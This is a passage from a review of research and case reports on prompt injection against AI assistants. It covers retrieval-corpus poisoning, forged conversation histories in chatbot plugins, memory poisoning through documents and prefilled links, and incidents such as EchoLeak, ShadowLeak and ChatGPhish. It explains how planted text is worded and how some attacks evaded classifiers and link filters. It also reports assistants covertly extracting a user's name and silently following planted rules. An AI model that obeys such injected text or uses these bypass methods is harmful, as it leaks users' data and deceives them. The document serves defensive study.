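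De Stefano and colleagues found that attacks were less effective when the corpus repeated legitimate information. Adjusting the system's settings helped little, and the most protective combination made its ordinary answers much worse. A shop that explains its returns policy on several pages may therefore be safer than one that explains it once, provided that the pages agree.

Since PoisonedRAG, other researchers have tried attacks that need only one planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one per question and reports better results than existing attacks. Chang, Li and colleagues (a separate group from the one that studied triggers) argue in *One Shot Dominance* that planting several documents makes an attack easier to notice. In the shop, even an inattentive moderator would find it odd if five new reviews all opened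 with the same question.

### Answers that are fluent but useless

An attacker may only want to keep a system from answering. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted documents that made a system discuss a question without answering it. They call this a soft failure; in a hard failure, the system openly refuses. When asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", a system under attack discusses the song at length but cites invented disagreements between sources and never commits to an answer.

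Each planted document began with the question, continued with a passage on the same subject that introduced some doubt, and ended with text that encouraged the model to hedge. The researchers refined this last part by running candidates through a system and rating how useful each answer was. They kept the candidates whose answers came closest to a target rating, which was low but above the rating for an open refusal. The attacker could therefore query the system and read its replies, but couldn't see its internal workings.

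The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three collections, choosing only questions that the system normally answered properly. A single planted document reached the top five results more than 94 percent of the time with both retrievers. With one retriever, the document caused soft failures in 80 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the collection and the model, and open refusals in less than 15 percent. Repeating the exact question in the document helped but wasn't essential. In one test, removing the question lowered the soft-failure rate from about 81 to 74 percent.

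With Mistral-7B, the rate of soft failures rose from 86 percent with four retrieved passages to 92 percent with ten. This seems at odds with De Stefano and colleagues' finding that redundant honest text helps. One explanation is that a false answer succeeds only if the model chooses it over the true one, whereas a document claiming that the sources disagree can succeed alongside any number of honest passages.

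Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues used a language model to rate how useful each answer was, and used the same kind of rating to refine the documents and measure success. This could favour documents that exploit quirks of the judge model, though they also checked the ratings against human readers and other judge models. Most of the tests used Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which date from 2023, with only limited trials on commercial systems. Newer models might assess the evidence better or give more hedged answers.

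The effect is closer to the distraction attack that Zahid and colleagues describe than that of most poisoning, because the model drifts away from the question without making a specific false claim. The planted text stays on topic, though, which is why the system retrieves it. The customer sees a cautious answer that she could easily blame on a poor website.

### Changing the question as well as the corpus

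A similarity score depends on the question as well as the passage, so an attacker can also raise it by altering the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *PIDP-Attack*. They planted passages that supported a false answer to a question of the attacker's choice, such as who directed the film *Inception*. They then appended text containing that question to whatever the user asked. The added text moved the embedding of the user's question closer to those of the planted passages. It also included an instruction to answer the attacker's question instead of the user's.

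This removes the need to predict what the user will ask. The attacker usually planted as many passages as the retriever passed on, so they could take up all the retrieved results. Across eight language models and three collections, the false answer appeared in 98.1 percent of responses on average, compared with 92 percent for PoisonedRAG. The added text alone, without planted passages, succeeded 45.8 percent of the time, so the planted passages contributed substantially.

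To achieve this improvement over PoisonedRAG, however, the attacker must be able to change users' questions on their way to the system, for example through a compromised browser plug-in or a server that relays messages. An attacker who can do this to the shop's customers has far more access than one who can only post reviews. Customers would also notice the attack, since a question about headphones would get an answer about a film director. The result is more relevant to operators who let several outside services handle a question before it reaches the retriever.

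### What "easy to embed" means in a retrieval system

Zahid and colleagues claim that off-topic details "can be embedded easily" in retrieval systems. This is plausible if embedding means getting text into the corpus. Anyone can send an e-mail, and many shops let any customer post a review. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. The system must still retrieve the planted text before it reaches a prompt.

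Under the second meaning, the claim gets the effect of subject matter backwards. Similarity ranking is best at excluding off-topic text, and in Chang and colleagues' tests the bare command was never retrieved. In the shop example, the invented figures included a 10 percent chance of selection and gave a review about a 4 percent chance of changing the answer. If the review contains only the puzzle, both chances fall close to zero. If a trigger fragment raises the chance of selection to 94 percent, the overall chance rises to about 38 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.94 × 0.5).

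The 38 percent figure depends on conditions that favor the attacker: the retriever has no reranker, the attacker guesses the embedding model well, the customer asks roughly the expected question, and the fragment and the command stay in the same passage when the software splits the review. Still, an attacker who lacks these advantages doesn't need much money or unusual access to make up for them, and can try many questions and wait. Writing a page to rank well for a particular question is also familiar work to anyone who has tried to raise a website's search ranking.

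Text that is relevant but unhelpful can be retrieved without this effort. A long complaint about a headphone battery, or a confident review describing last year's returns policy, can reach the top five results because it is about headphones or returns. Such a distractor is easy to plant, and its vector embedding is already close to the query's, whereas a decoy task such as the arithmetic puzzle must be placed inside a headphone review before the retriever will select it.

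## Studies of chat windows, links and saved memory

The software around the model stores the conversation and labels each part of the prompt, so it affects how much authority typed text has, even though that text doesn't have to be retrieved. Developers can fix some of this software's faults without changing the model.

### Chatbot plugins on public websites

A small shop usually installs a ready-made plugin rather than building its own assistant. The plugin puts a chat window on the shop's site and passes messages to a model from a company such as OpenAI. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*. Seven were for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten were commercial services that work on any site. The researchers left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk, which they considered less prone to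 these faults, so the results describe the cheaper end of the market.

To find sites that used the plugins, they searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 sites among 38.3 million domains, and 17,474 when they repeated the search on the April 2025 edition. A trace doesn't prove that the chatbot works, and when they checked 200 of the sites by hand, only 125 had one that answered. The others often failed because the owner had run out of OpenAI credit. If the same proportion holds for the whole 2024 list, about 6,500 sites had a working chatbot.

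They then installed each plugin on a test site of their own and inspected the traffic between the browser and the server.

### How a visitor can forge the conversation

Every chatbot needs somewhere to store the conversation between answers, and eight of the 17 plugins leave this to the visitor's browser. An ordinary exchange then works as follows:

1. The customer asks whether she can return her headphones, and her browser sends the question to the server.
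2. The server adds the shop's system prompt, gets an answer from the model and sends it back.
3. When she asks a second question, her browser sends the whole conversation again, with a label on each turn to show whose it is.
4. The server passes this conversation to the model without checking that the earlier turns are genuine.

Visitors can edit a request before their browser sends it. They can rewrite the assistant's earlier answer so that it seems to have agreed to do something else, or add turns that never took place. Seven of the eight plugins also accept invented system messages, so the model receives the visitor's instructions labelled as the shop's own. The eight plugins ran on about 8,000 of the sites, roughly half of which used the most common one.

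Kaya and colleagues tried to make chatbots reveal their system prompts on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most common plugin. Simply asking worked on 1 percent of the sites. A forged system message worked on 56 percent and a forged assistant turn on 55 percent, and at least one of the two worked on 219 sites, or 73 percent. The researchers had no copies of the real prompts, so they counted an attempt as successful if the reply looked like a system prompt. The leaks were mostly harmless in themselves, because 76 percent of the prompts closely followed publicly available templates.

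They also ran controlled tests on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which an attacker attempted three tasks. The first was to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. The second was to make a sales chatbot write computer code, which would let the attacker use a model at the shop's expense. In the third, the chatbot could post notices to one channel of Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the attacker tried to make it post a malicious link to a channel that the whole company reads.

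Only OpenAI's models accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, so the table gives the averages for the five OpenAI models. It compares the weakest of the three system prompts with the strictest, which tells the chatbot to refuse unrelated tasks and specifically forbids coding.

| Attacker's aim | Shop's system prompt | Success with a forged system message (%) | Success with a forged assistant turn (%) | Success with an ordinary message (%) |
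|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Weak | 54 | 34 | 12 |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 60 | 32 | 0 |
| Write code | Weak | 98 | 52 | 0 |
| Write code | Strict | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Post a malicious link | Weak | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Post a malicious link | Strict | 60 | 36 | 2 |

Each figure is based on 50 runs, so 2 percent is a single success. On these models, the attack almost never worked without a forged history but often worked with one. The strict system prompt protected well against the coding request, but the malicious link got through more often with that prompt than without it. Kaya and colleagues conclude that developers have to protect the instructions for using tools separately.

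A forged history affects only the attacker's own conversation, not other customers'. It can still harm the shop, which pays for the answers, and the chatbot may misuse the shop's tools. By April 2025, 144 chatbots on the most common plugin had tools switched on, and 42 of them had tools that the sites' developers had written for jobs such as tracking orders. A shop owner would also have trouble noticing the attack, because none of the eight plugins showed the forged turns in its dashboard.

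### Storing the history on the server

The developer can fix this fault by having the server keep its own copy of the conversation. The browser sends only the new message and a code that identifies the session. The server looks up the earlier turns, adds the new message under the user's label and passes everything to the model. A visitor can still edit the request, but it no longer contains earlier turns or role labels.

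If a developer prefers to leave the history in the browser, the server can digitally sign it with a secret key. The signature no longer matches if the visitor changes the text. It should cover the whole conversation, since a visitor could otherwise drop or rearrange genuine turns. Web developers have long followed the same principle elsewhere. For example, a shop's server looks up a product's price itself instead of accepting the price the browser sends.

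Kaya and colleagues reported the fault to the eight developers in October 2024. The developer of the most common plugin moved the history to its server by December. The developer of the second most common plugin replied that some of its features relied on modifying messages, and only added a warning to its logs. The other six had not fixed the fault when the study appeared. Together, the seven unrepaired plugins were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

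### Customer reviews that reach the chatbot

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can automatically collect text from the shop's website so the chatbot can answer questions about the shop's products. They take the visible text of each page without separating what the shop wrote from what customers wrote.

Kaya and colleagues checked whether chatbots on real sites had access to existing reviews, without planting anything on the sites. They picked 100 online shops at random from those with a working chatbot that used the most common plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots questions such as why a certain customer had complained about a product, and 13 gave details that came from the reviews.

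In those 13 shops, text written by strangers had therefore passed acceptance, extraction and selection, the first three of the four steps. With a sample of 100, the true share among shops using this plugin could plausibly be between 8 and 21 percent. The count may also be too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers.

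Researchers tested whether a chatbot would follow instructions in a planted review by building a simulated shop from 35 product pages of a company that sells water bottles. The review began with a product's name, which helped it get retrieved, followed by an instruction to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. They counted the attack as a success if the chatbot responded to a customer's question about the product by running the search and including the links in its answer.

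The result depended heavily on where the plugin put the retrieved text. Models learn to give tool results the least authority, but only one of the 15 plugins labelled the site's content as a tool result. Seven inserted it as a system message. In the simulation, the prompt injection in the review succeeded in about 36 percent of runs when the software added the review to the end of the system prompt, and about 9 percent when the review arrived as a tool result. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the review in 25 of 30 runs in the first case and 1 of 30 in the second.

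Some developers also put tags before and after retrieved text to mark it as data. When the review was in a tool result, the tags cut the OpenAI models' failures from 13 in 150 runs to 2. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the review's instructions more often with the tags, in 21 of 30 runs compared with 10 without them. A safeguard that works on one company's models may not work on another's.

A shop can avoid prompt injection through reviews by keeping them out of the chatbot's material. Kaya and colleagues wrote a program that finds the parts of a page where customers write, and it found the right parts on all ten shops they tried, with one false alarm. But the chatbot could not then tell customers what earlier buyers thought of a product, which may be one of the more useful things it does.

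Excluding the shop's own reviews also doesn't help if the chatbot can search the web, as 43 of the 144 chatbots with tools could. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Cornell University study in which as few as 13 words of user-written text were often enough to manipulate AI search agents. An attacker could therefore post on a public forum, which the shop doesn't control.

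### Links that fill in the message box

A web address can carry text after a question mark, which the page it opens can read. Search engines have long used this to open a results page for particular words. Many chat assistants accept messages the same way, so a link can open the assistant with a message already in the box. In some cases, the assistant acts on the message immediately. A blog might use this for a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant and asks it to summarize the article.

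Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding a second request to these buttons. After asking for the summary, the message told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and some had the assistant store whole passages of marketing copy.

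The attack takes little skill. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools that generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way for websites to build a presence in assistants' memory. The button can also look harmless, because it gives the reader the promised summary.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the recommendation. It says the effect differed between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its Copilot assistant. It also doesn't give the total number of links it examined, so the count of 31 companies can't be turned into a rate. Microsoft has some commercial interest in the threat, since it advises security teams to search for such links with its own e-mail security product.

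Unlike a planted web page, a prefilled link puts the attacker's message in the user's turn, so a model that has learned to distrust tool results will still treat it as a request from the user. An earlier attack called Reprompt also relied on prefilled links, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026).

Cross-site request forgery is a similar fault in which one website makes a visitor's browser act on another site where the visitor is logged in. A common remedy is for the second site to ask for confirmation before acting. An assistant can likewise fill in the message box and wait for the user to press send, then ask again before saving anything to memory. This stops the link from acting by itself, but a user who expects a summary may well press send without reading to the end of the message.

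### How saved memory carries an injection forward

The companies in Microsoft's study targeted the assistant's saved memory. An injection in a web page normally stops working when the page is no longer in the prompt, but if it gets the assistant to save a note, the note can influence conversations long afterward.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two formulas:

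M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the set of saved notes, and U is what the user sends in the first conversation, including any document. W selects new notes to save, giving the enlarged set M′. In a later conversation, the user sends U′, R selects the notes that seem relevant, and the model G writes the answer y. The attacker can influence only the document in U, so the attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false note, retrieves it later and acts on it.

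Suppose the headphone customer asks a general-purpose assistant to summarize an article about audio equipment. Text in the article leads the assistant to save a note that she prefers a certain brand. A month later she asks which headphones to buy, and the assistant recommends that brand because the note looks like a record of her own preference.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs of a document and a false note on six models. In 500 pairs, the note concerned the user's preferences or beliefs or the assistant's manner. In the other 200, the note would change how an agent carries out tasks, such as where it uploads files. An automated search produced wording that worked across many documents. The table shows how often each model saved the false note when it managed its own memory. It also shows how often each model acted on the note when the note was in the prompt and the new conversation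 was on a related subject.

| Model | Saved a note about behaviour (%) | Saved a note about actions (%) | Acted on a note about behaviour (%) | Acted on a note about actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
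| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

In the main tests, a separate model chose which notes to add to the new conversation. It chose the false note 90 to 98 percent of the time when the subject was related, and 3 to 18 percent when it wasn't. For GPT-5.5 and a note about behaviour, the attack has a roughly 50 percent chance of passing all three stages in a related conversation (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54). In unrelated conversations, the attack succeeded at most 5 percent of the time with any model.

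When a chat product selects saved notes by subject, much as a retrieval system selects documents, a false note about headphone brands is likely to affect questions about headphones and little else. Some products skip this selection, however. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing every saved note in the prompt.

The high rates at which assistants saved false notes came from attacks with optimised wording. A simpler attack, which put the false note in an invented user review, worked on GPT-5.5 4.2 percent of the time and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the note concerned behaviour. It worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro 62 percent of the time and on DeepSeek V4-Pro 79 percent of the time.

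The researchers also took some attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases. Because the attacks were selected for having already worked, these rates don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general, but the tests do show that the result isn't limited to a simulated assistant.

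A user may have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that imports a note containing an instruction to name a different payee in future expense summaries. The note is gone by the next session, but the agent still writes a complete, tidy summary with the wrong payee. The researchers tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. When an agent had saved a rule from outside material, it followed that rule in a later session in 59 to 76 percent of cases. On average, in 56 percent of cases the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of unusual behaviour.

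These percentages exclude cases in which the agent never saved the rule. The test made saving more likely, because the user asked the agent to adopt a working convention and repeated the request once if necessary. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues ran four unrelated sessions between planting the rule and giving the agent the task, and the rule's influence faded slowly. Among agents that had saved the rule, the share that followed it fell from 70 to 60 percent with one model and from 62.5 to 50 percent with the other.

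*Bad Memory* (2026) describes agents that keep their rules and knowledge in files. It reports that models sometimes refused to carry out a malicious instruction but left it in the file, where a later session or a weaker model could still follow it. Some agents deleted the planted text, while others moved it to a more trusted place. Tests of ChatGPT and Gemini in *PromptSleuth* (2025) showed that clearing the visible chat history doesn't remove the assistant's saved notes, which are stored separately.

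### Text the user supplies but did not write

In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the user gave the assistant the document that contained the attack. The same thing happens when the customer pastes in a courier's e-mail or uploads a PDF manual, so these cases also fall between direct and indirect injection. Microsoft separately lists cases in which someone persuades a user to copy a whole prompt that has a request to save something buried in the middle.

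An application can label uploaded text as coming from a file, although the file may contain hidden text that the user never saw. A browser can detect that a user pasted text but not who wrote it, and the same user may paste both her own notes and messages from strangers.

Even when an assistant knows exactly who wrote a pasted text, it has to infer from the request what the user wants done with it. Someone who pastes a colleague's list of instructions may want the assistant to follow them, while someone who pastes a suspicious e-mail probably wants an opinion on it. An attacker can write text that makes the wrong interpretation more plausible.

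### What remains after the repairs

Forged history is an ordinary web-security fault, and storing the conversation on the server removes it. Visitors can still type an injection into the message box. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, this almost never worked on the OpenAI models, but it made the three Gemini models post the malicious link in all 90 runs. Anthropic's small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also failed every time, while Anthropic's two larger models failed in 2 of 60 runs. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but a plugin with the history fault fixed still depends on its model to resist typed injections.

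Developers can just as easily correct the design error of putting reviews under the system label. The remaining 9 percent success rate comes from the model's failure to separate instructions from data, which no change to the plugin can fully fix. Attacks succeeded 40 to 75 percent less often when Kaya and colleagues added explicit warnings to each tool's instructions, but they didn't test attackers who adapted to the warnings.

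Saved memory is harder to fix because the assistant is supposed to learn things from the text it receives. A developer could stop it from saving anything it reads in a document or on a web page, but then a customer could no longer ask it to remember the return deadline in a shop's confirmation e-mail. If the developer allows such requests, the assistant has to decide which parts of the e-mail the customer meant, and it may mistake a planted sentence for one of them. The assistant could ask her to approve each note, shown with its source, which would give her a chance to catch false ones if she reads them.

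## Case reports from widely used assistants

Much of the news about prompt injection comes from case reports, in which someone successfully attacks a named product, tells the vendor and publishes an account. By contrast, researchers who run a plugin or memory system on their own machines can repeat an attack hundreds of times.

A good case report shows that, on a given date, text from a specific entry point could pass through a working product and have a specific effect. Testing the model alone can't show this, because the product's filters, retriever or display might stop the attack. But case reports rarely include the number of failed attempts, so they don't provide an attack success rate. They may also soon be out of date if the vendor changes the product.

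### Web pages that took over Bing Chat

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection and reported tests of the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant. The entry point was a web page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, which Bing Chat could read from a sidebar if the user allowed it. The researchers put instructions in comments in the page's code, which browsers don't display. They played the user themselves and kept the pages on their own computers so that the planted text couldn't affect anyone else.

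In one trial, the planted text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The tester asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the tester's plans and work. When the tester claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their own name. After the tester gave a name, Bing Chat recommended a link to a "secret online community". The link contained the name spelled backwards, so whoever ran the site could have read the name. The planted text set the goal but didn't suggest any of these topics or persuasion techniques. In other trials, Bing Chat offered a fake gift card, denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and refused to use *The New York Times* as a source.

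Greshake and colleagues also ran some less well-known trials that tried to make Bing Chat useless. They classify these as attacks on availability.

| What the planted text asked for | What Bing Chat did |
|---|---|
| A long task in the background before each answer | Often timed out without answering |
| A special token, which Bing Chat couldn't repeat, at the start of every sentence | Often returned a list of links with no text |
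| No use of the search function | Often complied, but not consistently |
| Look-alike letters in the search terms | Searched for the wrong thing, and sometimes made up an answer while citing the unrelated results |
| Invisible characters throughout the search results before answering from them | Took longer, and sometimes made up a summary |

The background task is an early decoy task and resembles the later *Overthink* attack on reasoning models. The other trials interfered with a step of the real task instead of adding an unrelated one, so they fit the definition of a distraction attack less well. The corrupted search terms may have been the hardest for a user to notice. Bing Chat displayed its search terms, but the look-alike letters made them appear normal, and the made-up answer came with citations.

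Greshake and colleagues say the planted instructions were simple to write and often worked on the first attempt. They left spelling mistakes in them to show how little skill the attack required. They also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden requests, but followed the same requests when they came from a page. This is good evidence that the attack was easy on Bing Chat in early 2023, but they didn't measure success rates. They considered this difficult in open-ended conversations, where the outcome depends on what the user asks next.

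The researchers ran some of their best-known demonstrations on applications they had built themselves, not on real products, using prepared e-mails and no access to real systems. In one, an e-mail made an assistant forward the attack to everyone in an address book. In another, a planted note took over the assistant again in a later session. The researchers also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Instructions in a code comment could influence its suggestions in small examples, but were much less effective in larger programs.

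Greshake and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft, and their account of the disclosure doesn't mention a reply. They call it a grey area whether this was a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could steer these models. The trials didn't test whether Bing Chat would obey a page it had found through its own search, because the sidebar skipped the step in which search selects a page. Greshake and colleagues believed the attack would work through search too, and cited anecdotes about people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages.

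### An e-mail to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's e-mails and documents. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a team of security researchers, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an e-mail. Ravia (2025) published the team's finding on the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

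The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to open the e-mail or follow a link. Copilot still had to retrieve the e-mail, as it would any message that seemed relevant to an employee's question. Suppose an employee of the headphone shop asks Copilot about a return, and it retrieves both a stranger's e-mail on the subject and a confidential list of supplier prices. The e-mail tells Copilot to put the most sensitive information it can see into a web address. When software requests that address, the prices reach the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see.

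Aim Labs had to get past several defences. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later analysis, describes how the e-mail evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections, and how the attack bypassed the code that removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers. Another defence limited the domains Copilot could contact, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The attack used that service to pass the data on.

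Microsoft finalised a patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or "high". Both agreed that the attacker needed no special access and no action from the victim. These scores describe how much damage a flaw could do and what an attacker needs to exploit it. They don't estimate how often Copilot would have retrieved the e-mail or obeyed it, so an attack that usually fails could still score 9.3.

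The claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind depends on the words "zero-click". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In those attacks, as he describes them, planted instructions make an assistant put private data into a link, and the attacker receives the data when the user clicks. EchoLeak used the same underlying method but didn't need the click, which makes it more dangerous.

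### Hidden text in a Gmail inbox

Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attacks is reassuring only if Microsoft would have noticed them. ShadowLeak, another case that began with an e-mail, shows why customers often can't check for themselves. It involved ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and compiles reports. The user had connected a Gmail account so that the agent could read the inbox. The e-mail contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data.

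*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent made this request from OpenAI's servers. The user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might therefore have no record of it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the fault in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved. The case is not evidence that anyone used the attack against the public, but a customer who checked their own computer for signs of it could easily have found nothing.

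### Calendar invitations that steered Gemini

Strangers can also put text in a person's calendar, because many people let anyone send them an invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, published in August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair put instructions in the titles of calendar events and sent the invitations to accounts that used Google's Gemini. When the user then asked Gemini an ordinary question about upcoming events, it read the planted title along with the others.

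The planted text contained instructions for Gemini to take actions such as deleting events, opening a video call or controlling lights and other connected devices in the user's home. Some versions included an instruction to wait until the user wrote a routine reply such as "thanks", which made the action seem to follow from the user's own message. The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, some using e-mails or shared documents as the entry point. Google introduced specific protections after they reported the problem.

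The researchers rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks. These ratings combine their judgements of how likely and how harmful each threat was, much like the danger scores that Zahid and colleagues assigned, so the figure is not a success rate. When the researchers took Google's protections into account, their ratings fell to between very low and medium.

### False alerts in ChatGPT's summaries

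*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, describes an attack through the same entry point that Greshake and colleagues used, a web page that the user asks an assistant to read. Permiso added text to a project description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later to an ordinary page of its own. Permiso's tester opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option that sends it to ChatGPT for a summary.

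The planted text contained instructions for ChatGPT to follow a fixed layout, with a normal summary followed by a notice about a new device on the user's account. ChatGPT produced both. The notice contained a working link to an address the attacker chose, and nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page. As with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the user still received the summary they had asked for.

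In another version, the notice included an image stored on an outside server. ChatGPT's website loaded it automatically, which gave the server's owner the user's IP address, the browser they used and the time the answer appeared. The image could also be a QR code. If the user scanned it, their phone opened the attacker's page, so the protections on their computer could not check the address.

The attack depends on the model following instructions from a page it was only supposed to summarise, and on the website turning the resulting text into live links and images. Permiso stresses that Firefox isn't to blame, since it only passes the page along. OpenAI could fix the display by blocking outside images and marking links that come from a summarised page. The model might still write a false alert, but the alert would be less convincing and couldn't send data to the attacker by itself. The immediate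 damage is much smaller than in EchoLeak, because the attacker learns only a few technical details unless the user follows the link or scans the code.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Permiso described a similar attack in March, using e-mails that Microsoft Copilot summarised. Permiso argues that web pages make the attack more dangerous, because spam filters screen e-mails and people have learned to be suspicious of them. But the attacker has to get the victim to visit the page, whereas they can send an e-mail directly to a chosen person.

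Permiso submitted its first report on ChatGPhish on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details provided. On 1 May, Permiso sent a longer report with screenshots and clearer steps. The second report was first marked "not applicable" and later closed as a duplicate of an existing report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published its findings on 29 May.

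The researchers dispute the second closure. They deny that the report was a duplicate and got no answer when they tried to contest the decision, according to Origo, a Hungarian news site relaying a story from The Register. OpenAI didn't answer The Register's questions either.

It is not clear which earlier report OpenAI meant. Origo says it was the researchers' own first submission, while Permiso refers only to "a previously reported issue". If it was their own, OpenAI treated the detailed version as a repeat of one it had already closed for lack of detail. If it came from someone else, OpenAI already knew about the problem, and Permiso's finding was less new than it seemed. Permiso also changed its claims between the two submissions, which may have added to the confusion. It named cross-site scripting, a serious fault that lets an attacker run code in someone else's web page, in the title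 of the first report but not the second.

Neither closure shows that the attack failed. Permiso's screenshots are good evidence that it worked on at least a few pages in spring 2026, but they don't show how many attempts Permiso made. eWeek reported in *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* that OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem, but it inferred this from the timeline of the reports. Establishing whether the attack still worked would take a new test.

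### Which attacks become case reports

Researchers publish attacks that work, which makes prompt injection look more reliable than it is. Suppose someone tries 200 differently worded e-mails on an assistant, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of success. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The published report would describe a genuine attack, but its readers wouldn't know about the roughly 198 e-mails that failed. A researcher whose first e-mail worked could publish much the same report. Greshake and colleagues' remark that their first drafts often succeeded is therefore useful, although they don't say how many did.

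Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting faults, also affect which attacks people look for. They generally reward the first person to report a serious fault that the company can reproduce. An attack that steals a login key qualifies more easily than one that makes an assistant ramble, so researchers have little reason to spend weeks on distraction attacks. The lack of recent case reports about distraction attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare or difficult.

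The Hacker News mentions one deliberate use of irrelevant text. Phishing emails have carried hidden passages from a newsletter or a romance novel to make an AI-based mail filter classify the emails as harmless. The passages serve as distractors and need no command. However, the filter was not a chat assistant, and the article doesn't report how often the trick worked.

Publicity also affects which cases become known. Aim Labs and Permiso both belong to companies that sell security products, and an attack with a memorable name draws attention to those companies. Their findings can still be accurate, and Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak, but the number of named attacks partly reflects how many companies are looking for them. The same Hacker News article lists a dozen other recent findings about AI products, from prompt injections to insecure browser extensions, though such a list is a poor guide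 to how often users encounter an attack.

Other biases make the problem look smaller. Criminals don't usually publish their methods, and a victim may never learn why an assistant gave a strange answer. A vendor can fix its own service without telling anyone, and a report it closes as a duplicate may never become public. Case reports can therefore exaggerate how often a single attempt succeeds while missing many of the ways an attack could succeed. Scans of the web for planted instructions avoid some of these biases because they don't depend on anyone reporting an attack.

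Case reports also become harder to check as products change. BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in AI agent, had a fault that let hidden instructions in an article trick a user into approving a login request. Its developers fixed this in version 0.32.0. Because BrowserOS is open source, a researcher could in principle install an older version and repeat the attack many times to measure its success rate, if the underlying model was still available. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT run on their vendors' servers, so outsiders lose access to the old version after an update. They can't rerun the Copilot of January 2025, for example, and can only test whether a new attack e-mail works on the current version.

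## Counts of planted instructions on the web and in documents

Scans of web pages or files find planted instructions whether or not a model ever obeyed them, so they include the failed attempts that case reports leave out. They can show how often people try the attack but not how often it succeeds, because most scans look only for the text itself. This covers little more than the first of the four steps, in which a site or document accepts the text.

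### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of such a scan in *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers used Common Crawl, the archive Kaya and colleagues searched for chatbot plugins. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. The archive contains little social media because the crawler skips pages behind a login.

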